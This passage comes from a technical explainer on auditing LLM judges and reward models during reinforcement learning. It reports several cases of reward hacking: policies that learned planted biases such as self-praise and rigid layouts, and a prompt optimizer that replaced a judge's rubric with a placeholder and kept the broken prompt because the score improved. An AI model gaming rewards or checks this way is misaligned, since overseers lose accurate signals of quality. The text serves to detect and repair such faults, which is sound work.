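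The team compared this with scoring each graded output separately. Training the policy with the ranked version raised the hit rate of its predicted product tags from 31.2% to 32.6% and the share of captions that people rated as high quality from 37.6% to 40.7%. Both versions use a scalar model, so the comparison doesn't show how replacing the judge with the scalar model affected the policy. The evaluation also doesn't measure how often the scalar model agrees with the judge.

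*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* calls the resulting scores "more informative" than the grades. They are finer-grained, but the loss never compares two outputs with the same grade. So if one Bad caption scores 0.1 and another 0.3, the difference comes from the scalar model, not from any verdict. A reader also can't tell from the scores whether either caption was irrelevant or had some other defect, which the judge's separate evaluations would show.

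The judge keeps grading new outputs, and the scalar reward model is retrained on those grades without further human labelling. This helps the scalar model keep up with changes in the policy, but it also passes on any mistake the judge keeps making. The fine-tuned judge agreed with people only 70.1% of the time on whether a caption was Superior.

### LatentGRM: steps without words

In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's intermediate steps but represent them as continuous states instead of words. Their judge, LatentGRM, reads a request, a rubric and two answers, produces a sequence of usually 64 to 79 states, and then names the better answer. The text judge they compare it with writes about 580 to 720 tokens.

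A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. When it writes text, it picks one token and feeds that token's embedding back in as its next input. LatentGRM instead feeds back a weighted mixture of ten embeddings:

$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} w_{i,v}\, E[v]$$

$S_i$ is the set of the ten most probable tokens at step $i$, and $E[v]$ is the embedding of token $v$. The weights $w_{i,v}$ of these ten tokens add up to 1. A state might be mostly "met", with some "satisfied" and a little of eight other words. Someone could print that list, but each state replaces about eight tokens of a written evaluation, so the list wouldn't read as a sentence.

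Training uses 35,612 written evaluations and has two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses each chunk of about eight tokens in an evaluation into one state, while a decoder learns to recover the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from the states so far. Chunks end at sentence and criterion boundaries where possible, which gave 1.8 points more accuracy across four benchmark domains than cutting the text after every eighth token.

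In the second stage, the judge learns to produce the states without seeing the written evaluation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(w_i \,\|\, q_i\big) + \mathrm{CE}(\text{verdict})$$

The first term is small when the judge's predicted token probabilities $q_i$ match the encoder's weights, and the second is small when the judge gives the right verdict. Random noise in the weights makes each run slightly different, so LatentGRM can be run several times and the verdict decided by vote.

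Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a text judge trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base model on the same records. With five votes each, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% over eight benchmark domains and the text judge 68.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, LatentGRM averaged 67.8% and the text judge 67.0%.

The larger model's lead comes entirely from one domain, Focus, which tests whether a judge can recognise good answers that stay on topic. Over the other seven domains, both judges average 66.3%. The next table adds a judge trained to output only the verdict, again with 8 billion parameters and five votes:

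| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.6% | 67.4% | 41.6% | 86.6% |
| Written evaluation | 91.8% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 81.1% |
| LatentGRM | 89.9% | 73.0% | 43.4% | 87.5% |

The verdict-only judge did almost as well as LatentGRM on Focus, so writing out the evaluation may have hurt the text judge there. LatentGRM's states seem to help most on hard chat, where LatentGRM beat the verdict-only judge by 5.6 points.

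LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times faster than the text judge on these four domains. On Focus, it judged 2,970 comparisons in 338 seconds on eight GPUs, while the text judge took 2,350 seconds. A continuous step takes about as long as writing a token, so LatentGRM is faster because it takes about nine times fewer steps. At that ratio, the 2.0 million tokens in the earlier training example would become about 230,000 steps, which is still more work than a scalar model needs.

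### What the states carry

People can't read a sequence of states as they would a rationale, but researchers can test whether the states influence the verdict. For 398 pairs of chat answers, Yuan and colleagues had another language model rewrite one criterion in each rubric so that it favoured a particular answer. In one pair, the question is who created Superman. Answer A gives several sentences of background, while answer B is a single sentence. The original criterion rewards a concise answer, and the edited one rewards "thorough and enriching details".

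The edits shifted the log-odds towards the favoured answer by 4.58 on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference. Paraphrasing the criterion had a much smaller effect.

Some of that shift could come directly from the edited rubric in the prompt rather than through the states. To test this, the team restored the original rubric and inserted only the states that the judge had produced under the edited one. The shift was still 2.75, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference, so the states do affect the verdict.

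The test doesn't show what the states represent, though. States that recorded only a growing preference for answer A could carry over just as well as states that recorded which criteria A met.

To recover the missing detail, the team trained a separate interpreter model to turn saved states back into a written evaluation. It runs after judging, so it doesn't slow down the verdicts. On 607 test records, it had a macro-F1 of 98.9% at recovering whether each criterion was met, partly met or not met. A version given the request, rubric and answers but no states scored 40.2%.

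However, the states in this test came from the encoder, which had compressed a teacher's written evaluation. The result shows that the interpreter can decompress that evaluation. When LatentGRM judges a new pair, it produces its own states, and there is no original text to recover. Those states might contain a similar evaluation of each criterion, or just enough information to reach a verdict, with the interpreter filling in the rest from the rubric and answers, which it also receives.

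Fluent text wouldn't be enough evidence. The version without states got most of the detail about the criteria wrong, yet the wording of its evaluations still overlapped with the originals by 63%, compared with 79% for the full interpreter.

The interpreter can also make mistakes when the states come from a teacher's text. One problem is to count the arrangements of the letters in "MADAM". An answer states the right formula but gets 60 instead of 30. The teacher's evaluation marks the criterion about applying the formula as not met, but the interpreter's version marks it as met. Both give the same final preference, so checking only the verdict would miss the error.

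A further experiment did use the judge's own states. The interpreter turned them into written feedback, which another model used to revise 240 answers. The revisions fixed 80.5% of the unmet criteria, compared with 78.7% using the text judge's feedback and 54.1% with no feedback. They also broke 1.9% of the criteria that the answers had already met, compared with 4.7% using the text judge's feedback. The interpreter's feedback is clearly useful, but the interpreter could have identified many of the faults without the states, because its prompt contained the rubric, which the revising model didn't have. The experiment had no control in which the interpreter wrote feedback without the states.

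A more direct test would be to give the interpreter the original rubric and states produced under an edited one, then check whether its text changes only on the edited criterion.

### Programs that people can read

Distillation can also produce a readable judge that takes little compute to run. To build one, called PAJAMA, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs per dataset, each scoring an answer on one of ten qualities, such as relevance or clarity. They discarded programs that did worse than chance on labelled examples and kept the best 8 to 21.

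To compare two answers, each program votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the gap is below that program's threshold. A statistical model then combines the votes, giving more weight to programs that appear more reliable.

The programs chose the labelled winner 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets. OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model prompted as a judge, reached 79.7%, but the programs judged 47 times as many pairs per second. The strongest language models reached nearly 88%. The programs did best on the two datasets with GPT-4 labels (81.1% and 88.8%) and scored between 67.8% and 72.2% on the three that involve human labels. The team had removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so all these figures are somewhat higher than they would be otherwise.

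A program's code shows exactly how it computes a score, but that score is often not a sound measure of quality. One program in the paper measures logical coherence partly by whether successive passages use similar words. A reader of the code can see that a repetitive answer might score well on this measure, which would be much harder to notice in a scalar model.

Readers can also correct the code. The team asked a coding agent to look for biases, and it removed bonuses for features such as numbered lists and bullet points. Adding decorative formatting to an answer changed the verdict in 23.1% of cases before the edits and 13.7% afterwards. However, the decorated answer's overall win rate rose from 48.9% to 53.3%. The answers in each pair were equally good, so an unbiased judge would choose the decorated one about half the time, and this increase may not matter much. Still, it shows that even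 someone who can read a program may not predict every effect of an edit.

Distilling the programs' verdicts into a scalar model loses the transparency of the programs. The distillation cost about $7 per dataset, and the resulting models scored 55.8% and 61.6% on RewardBench, better than the models trained on GPT-4's labels but still too weak for most uses.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) offers another score that takes little compute and includes a readable step, without distillation. A small language model reads only the answer and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. For refund email B, the guess would probably leave out the order number, and a reader could see why the score was low. On RewardBench 2, 13 small models averaged 34.5% with this method and 21.0%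 with the best ordinary judging prompt, where random guessing would give 25%. The method can't detect every fault, because a model couldn't guess some instructions, such as the user's 80-word limit, from either refund email.

### Written judgements on a sample

A developer can use a low-compute score for every answer and still get written judgements on some of them. PAJAMA sends a pair of answers to a language model when its programs disagree or their combined vote is close, and prompts the model to justify its choice. Sending the least certain 42% of pairs to OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the programs alone and 81.6% for the language model alone. It was also more than twice as fast as using the language model for every pair.

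This improves accuracy but is a poor way to audit the score, because a bias that all the programs share never reaches the judge. E-GRM's consensus test has the same weakness. The developer also needs a random sample to estimate how often the score is wrong.

Suppose a scalar model scores every answer in the earlier training example, and the judge compares 100 random pairs of the policy's answers in each step. At 1,000 tokens per judgement, the comparisons take 100,000 tokens per step, about a twentieth of what judging every answer would take. If the judge and the scalar model prefer different answers in 12 of the 100 pairs, the estimated disagreement rate is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the disagreement rate stays the same for 20 steps, pooling their pairs brings the standard error below 1 point.

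The trend in disagreement between the scalar model and the judge is usually more informative than the rate at any one point. The scalar model learned from an earlier policy's answers, while the current policy is learning to write answers that score well. If disagreement rises from 12% to 25% during training, the policy has probably moved towards answers on which the scalar model agrees with the judge less often. The developer can then read the judgements for the pairs where they disagree, stop the run, or have the judge label the new answers and retrain the scalar model.

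Some disagreement is noise, because a judge can change its verdict on identical input, as the OSReward judges did. Running the judge twice on part of the sample would show how much of the 12% is noise.

Disagreement also doesn't show whether the judge or the scalar model is wrong. The judge might have miscounted the words in refund email A while the scalar model happened to rank the emails correctly. To find out, someone has to read the judgement and check it against the emails. Even a sound judgement explains only the judge's verdict, not why the scalar model gave email A a score of 1.3.

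A small sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one pair in 200, a sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including it. With a new sample of 100 at each of ten steps, the chance rises above 99%, but a reader would still have to notice the fault among 1,000 judgements. Sampling extra pairs from the highest-scoring answers would help, because training makes those answers more common, but the developer would have to exclude the extra pairs when estimating the overall rate.

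Agreement can also be misleading. The judge might prefer email A because it includes the order number, while the scalar model prefers it because it is longer. They would disagree only on pairs where the shorter email includes the number and the longer one doesn't. If the judge also favours length, the scalar model will probably have learned that bias from its verdicts. The two could then agree on every sampled pair while the policy's emails grow longer, and the developer would notice only by checking something outside both models, such as the word count.

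## Finding reward errors from saved judgements

A developer can detect a preference for long answers by counting words, but only if they think to check. Saved judgements can suggest what to check, because a judge's reasons often shift when the policy learns to produce something the judge rewards. The developer can then test this by editing answers and scoring them again, which works even if the written reasons don't reflect what determined the scores.

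### What to save with each reward

| Saved item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer (both answers, in order, for a pairwise judge) | Checking the reasons and judging the answer again |
| Rationale, with the full reasoning trace if available | Sorting the reasons and following them over time |
| Verdict as the judge wrote it, and the number that training used | Finding parsing and scoring errors |
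| Rubric version and judge version, including prompt and sampling settings | Telling a change in the judge from a change in the policy |
| Training step and the group of answers scored together | Plotting trends and recomputing the final reward |

Saved judgements take little storage. The earlier training example, with 2,048 judgements of 1,000 tokens per step, produces about 8 megabytes of text per step, or 8 gigabytes over 1,000 steps.

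Saving both the judge's written reply and the recorded score makes it possible to check one against the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automated loops that rewrite prompts to raise a score, describes a case where this would have helped. In one loop, which was tuning a judge of code quality, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any scores, and the evaluation code silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every quality. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. A person eventually noticed, but a script comparing the judge's replies with the recorded scores would have found the error immediately.

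### Sampling and sorting the reasons

A random sample of 200 judgements every 200 steps is enough to track the reasons the judge commonly gives. The developer should also have the judge score the same set of old answers at each of those steps. Since the answers are fixed, a lasting shift in the reasons given for them must come from the judge, its prompt or its rubric.

The next step is to sort the reasons into types such as accuracy, completeness, tone, formatting and length. A language model can do this if a person checks some of its labels, because a phrase like "clear structure" could mean a well-ordered argument or a lot of bullet points.

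Recording the reasons against each verdict also helps. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that explains a judge's decisions in a because-despite format. For refund email A, the entry might be "because it includes the order number, despite breaking the word limit". If such entries become common, the judge is detecting broken limits but giving them too little weight, which needs a different repair from failing to detect them.

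The figures in this table are invented. Each row covers 200 randomly chosen judgements, sorted by their main reason, along with human ratings of the same answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training step | Main reason is good formatting | Main reason is accuracy | Mean reward | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 41% | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 12% | 39% | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 23% | 32% | 0.64 | 3.4 |
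| 600 | 31% | 27% | 0.71 | 3.4 |

The rise from 8% to 31% is about six times its standard error, so it isn't sampling noise. The reward also rises while people see no improvement, so reward hacking is the most likely explanation.

Someone may instead have changed the rubric at step 300, which the version numbers and the fixed set of answers would show. Or the policy's answers to each prompt may have become so similar in substance that they differ mainly in formatting. The judge would then be right to mention formatting, but the reward would still mostly train the policy to improve its formatting.

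*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks two other measures worth plotting next to the reasons: how often answers in the same group get identical rewards, and how often a judge's critique is consistent with its verdict. If ties become more common, the judge is no longer telling the answers apart. If critiques and verdicts stop matching, the shares of stated reasons are a poor guide to why the judge reached its verdicts.

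### Confirming a fault by editing answers

To test whether formatting affects the scores, the developer removes it from a sample of answers and has the judge score them again. A script can strip out bold type and bullet points. Changing the tone requires a language model, which usually makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting twice. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

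$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Here $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten without the feature, and the outer $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts the feature back. Suppose a judge adds 0.15 for a cheerful tone and 0.07 for clean spelling, and a cheerful answer with typos scores 0.75. The first rewrite removes the cheerfulness but also corrects the typos, so it scores 0.67. Comparing it with the original would give cheerfulness a value of only 0.08. The second rewrite restores the cheerful tone and scores 0.82, 0.15 above the first.

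The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same accidental changes when adding a feature as when removing it, and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature. A rewriter that shortens answers only when it makes them less cheerful would break the first assumption. Reber and colleagues developed the method for scalar reward models, but it also works with a judge that gives scores, preferably averaged over several judgements.

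Plausible explanations often fail tests like this. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest which features made a scalar reward model score one answer above another. They added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The scores moved as expected in both tests for only 35% to 38% of the features, depending on the reward model. Smaller explainer models trained on the test results reached 38% to 48%. A judge might explain its own verdicts better than GPT-4o explains another model's scores, but its reasons still need testing.

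### Repairing the judge and rescoring old answers

If the edits confirm the fault, the developer can change the rubric or the judge's prompt or weights, save the result as a new version, and rescore the old answers. Suppose the developer in the invented example replaces the criterion "clear presentation" with "the layout suits the request". The average reward falls from 0.71 to 0.47 for answers from step 600, but only from 0.42 to 0.41 for answers from step 0. Most of the apparent gain during training therefore came from formatting.

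The repair needs testing on human-rated answers that the developer didn't use to design it. Wahi tuned the code-quality judge's prompt on 15 code directories until 80% of the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores. With the same prompt, 51.9% matched exactly on the full set of 54 directories.

Rewording a rubric may not help much. In a separate series of tests on the 54 directories, the original prompt matched the reference score exactly on 25. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and verification steps gave between 23 and 25 exact matches. A sixth version kept the rubric but put the rationale before the score, and gave 28. Wahi considers this the most effective change, but it gained only three matches over the original prompt, and another model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

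Other repairs change how training uses the rubric or retrain the reward model:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list.
- He and colleagues insert the suspect feature into the worse answer of a human-labelled pair, then train the reward model to keep preferring the better answer.
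- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also fine-tunes reward models on edited answers, with 1,000 examples each for preferences for length and for vagueness.

These repairs don't undo what the policy has already learned. The saved training steps show roughly when the reasons began to shift, so the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with the repaired judge.

### Training runs with planted biases

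To find out whether training records reveal reward hacking, researchers need runs where they know when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by planting biases. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature:

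$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The four features were particular words, a polite closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid layout. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on either instruction-following prompts or medical questions, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature that earned the bonus. The exceptions were polite closings on the instruction prompts and the layout on medical questions, probably because the policy rarely produced them there.

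The team dated the start of hacking to the step by which the full reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The last column shows estimates from the best detector, which had no access to the clean reward or the bonus.

| Prompts | Planted feature | Hacking began at step (range) | Best detector's estimate |
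|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Rigid layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The policy generally found a feature sooner if it was common in good answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy exploited it last. Self-praise also did the most damage. On HealthBench, a medical test, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

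The best detector was the team's Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that reads training records, runs its own calculations and keeps track of hypotheses. The team compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with two simpler monitors that checked three answers at each of 16 steps. The table shows each detector's total error in estimating when hacking began.

| Detector | Runs missed, out of 6 | Total error in steps |
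|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 269 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 274 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 420 |
| Monitor without scores | 3 | 217 over three runs |
| Monitor with scores | 3 | 300 over three runs |

None of these detectors received the judge's written reasons. RHDA and Claude Code received the training step, prompt, rubric, answer and overall score. The monitors received the policy's reasoning and its answer, and one of them also received the score. The study therefore shows that hacking can be detected from answers and scores, but it did not test whether the judge's written reasons would have helped.

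The agent's successful searches followed a pattern that a person could copy. It compared early, middle and late answers, picked a suspect feature, counted how often it appeared at widely spaced steps, and then looked closely at the steps where the count rose. In an exploratory trial, an agent that mostly compared the first and last checkpoints concluded that the hacking began at the last one, step 631, but it had begun around step 116.

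All six test runs involved hacking, so the results don't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. RHDA also sometimes identified roughly when hacking began but got the cause wrong. In the run that rewarded polite closings, the version using Qwen3.5-397B gave growing length as the cause. A developer who acted on that would have penalized long answers and left the bonus in place. A judge's reasons might prevent this mistake, but this experiment is poorly suited to testing that, because the clean judge had no part in the bonus and any explanation from the second judge would have named the feature.

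### Published cases are rare

Few published cases describe someone finding a reward fault by reading a judge's reasons. The clearest are in Wahi's report, where the loops rewrote prompts instead of training a model's weights. In one, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as "defensive". The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

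In another case, an AI agent reviewing a contract correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. The judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict saw that the judge had treated a typo as more serious than the illegal term.

These examples show that written reasons can help diagnose an error. In the first case, human scores were already available for comparison, so the written reasons may have been more useful for explaining the error than for finding it. No published account seems to describe a reinforcement learning run in which the judge's written reasons were the first sign of a faulty reward, although developers may have found such faults privately.

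### Testing a judge without reading its text

Zang and colleagues' Reward Auditor needs only scores. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer. It then changes the prompt or the answers in a way that shouldn't matter and records the drop in confidence, $\Delta_i$, for each pair. The effect size is the average drop divided by its standard deviation:

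$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}$$

Dividing an average drop of 0.04 by a standard deviation of 0.10 gives 0.4. If the change had no systematic effect, confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore flips the signs of the drops at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The procedure also corrects for running several tests at once.

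The ten changes include typos, an irrelevant web link, synonyms, translation, extra length and Markdown formatting. Of the 26 reward models tested on chat, 22 had a statistically significant drop in confidence under at least one change. Synonyms and translation had the worst effects, and translation lowered the confidence of all three generative models in the test.

The audit also predicted how well policies would train under similar conditions. For each of ten reward models, the team trained one policy on clean data and another with the changes present. The higher a model's risk in the audit, the worse the second policy did relative to the first (rank correlation −0.88). The team picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to strengthen such a correlation.

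A judge's fault does little harm if the policy never writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which faults a policy would exploit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote various worthless answers, such as a lone "{", and how often the judge accepted each as correct. They call the product of these two rates exposure. If the policy writes such an answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers gives about six undeserved rewards.

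In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a fault, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that fault in only six. The team had to teach the policy the exploiting answers beforehand, because it almost never wrote them by itself. The experiment therefore shows which fault a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how often policies exploit faults in ordinary training. Exposure is still useful for deciding which suspected faults to investigate first.

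Both methods can find biases that a judge never mentions, but only among the changes or answers that someone thought to test. Reward Auditor would probably detect a preference for Markdown, but not one for the word "empower", which one of Wang and colleagues' policies learned to repeat. A rationale that accurately gave the judge's reasons could reveal such a preference even if nobody had suspected it.

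### What saved judgements miss

A judge may never state the reason that decided its verdict, as the experiments with swapped date labels showed. The stated reasons then look the same throughout training even as the policy exploits the unstated bias. If the reward rises while the stated reasons and human ratings stay flat, the developer should look for changes in the answers, such as their length or repeated phrases.

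A reader may also miss a reward error because they share the judge's taste. The policy that Wang and colleagues trained to praise itself on instruction prompts scored much lower than the cleanly trained policy on IFBench (23.7 against 33.3) but slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5), where a language model compares answers. The team suspects that this judge favored some of the same habits. A person who likes confident answers could similarly read "confident and well organized" in a judgement without suspecting a problem.

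A rubric can also leave out something important, so that every saved mark is correct but the reward is still wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced hacking but didn't end it. The policies' answers still became more complete but less factually accurate, less concise and less relevant. The paper checked the training judge with a panel of models from other families, but acknowledges that the panel could miss the same errors.

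Other errors occur before or after the judge writes its judgement. In one of Wahi's loops, a data-import bug had labelled some contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The judge followed the labels and penalized an agent for correctly reporting the missing clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

The formula that combines scores can also cause reward errors. In a weighted average, an answer can make up for a serious fault by meeting several easy criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore handles critical violations, such as repetitive text, separately when combining scores.

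GRPO can also turn the same judgement into very different training signals. If a judge wrongly accepts one answer in a group of eight and rejects the rest, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts five others as well, the answer gets only the 0.54 worked out earlier. Its rationale could be identical in both groups, but it has more than four times the effect on the policy in the first. This may be why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, where most honest answers fail.

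A developer can catch parsing and arithmetic errors by recomputing each reward from the saved verdicts and comparing it with the reward used in training. This check wouldn't reveal the normalization effect, because the formula is working as designed, so the developer also has to save the final advantages and look for groups where a single answer received a very large advantage.
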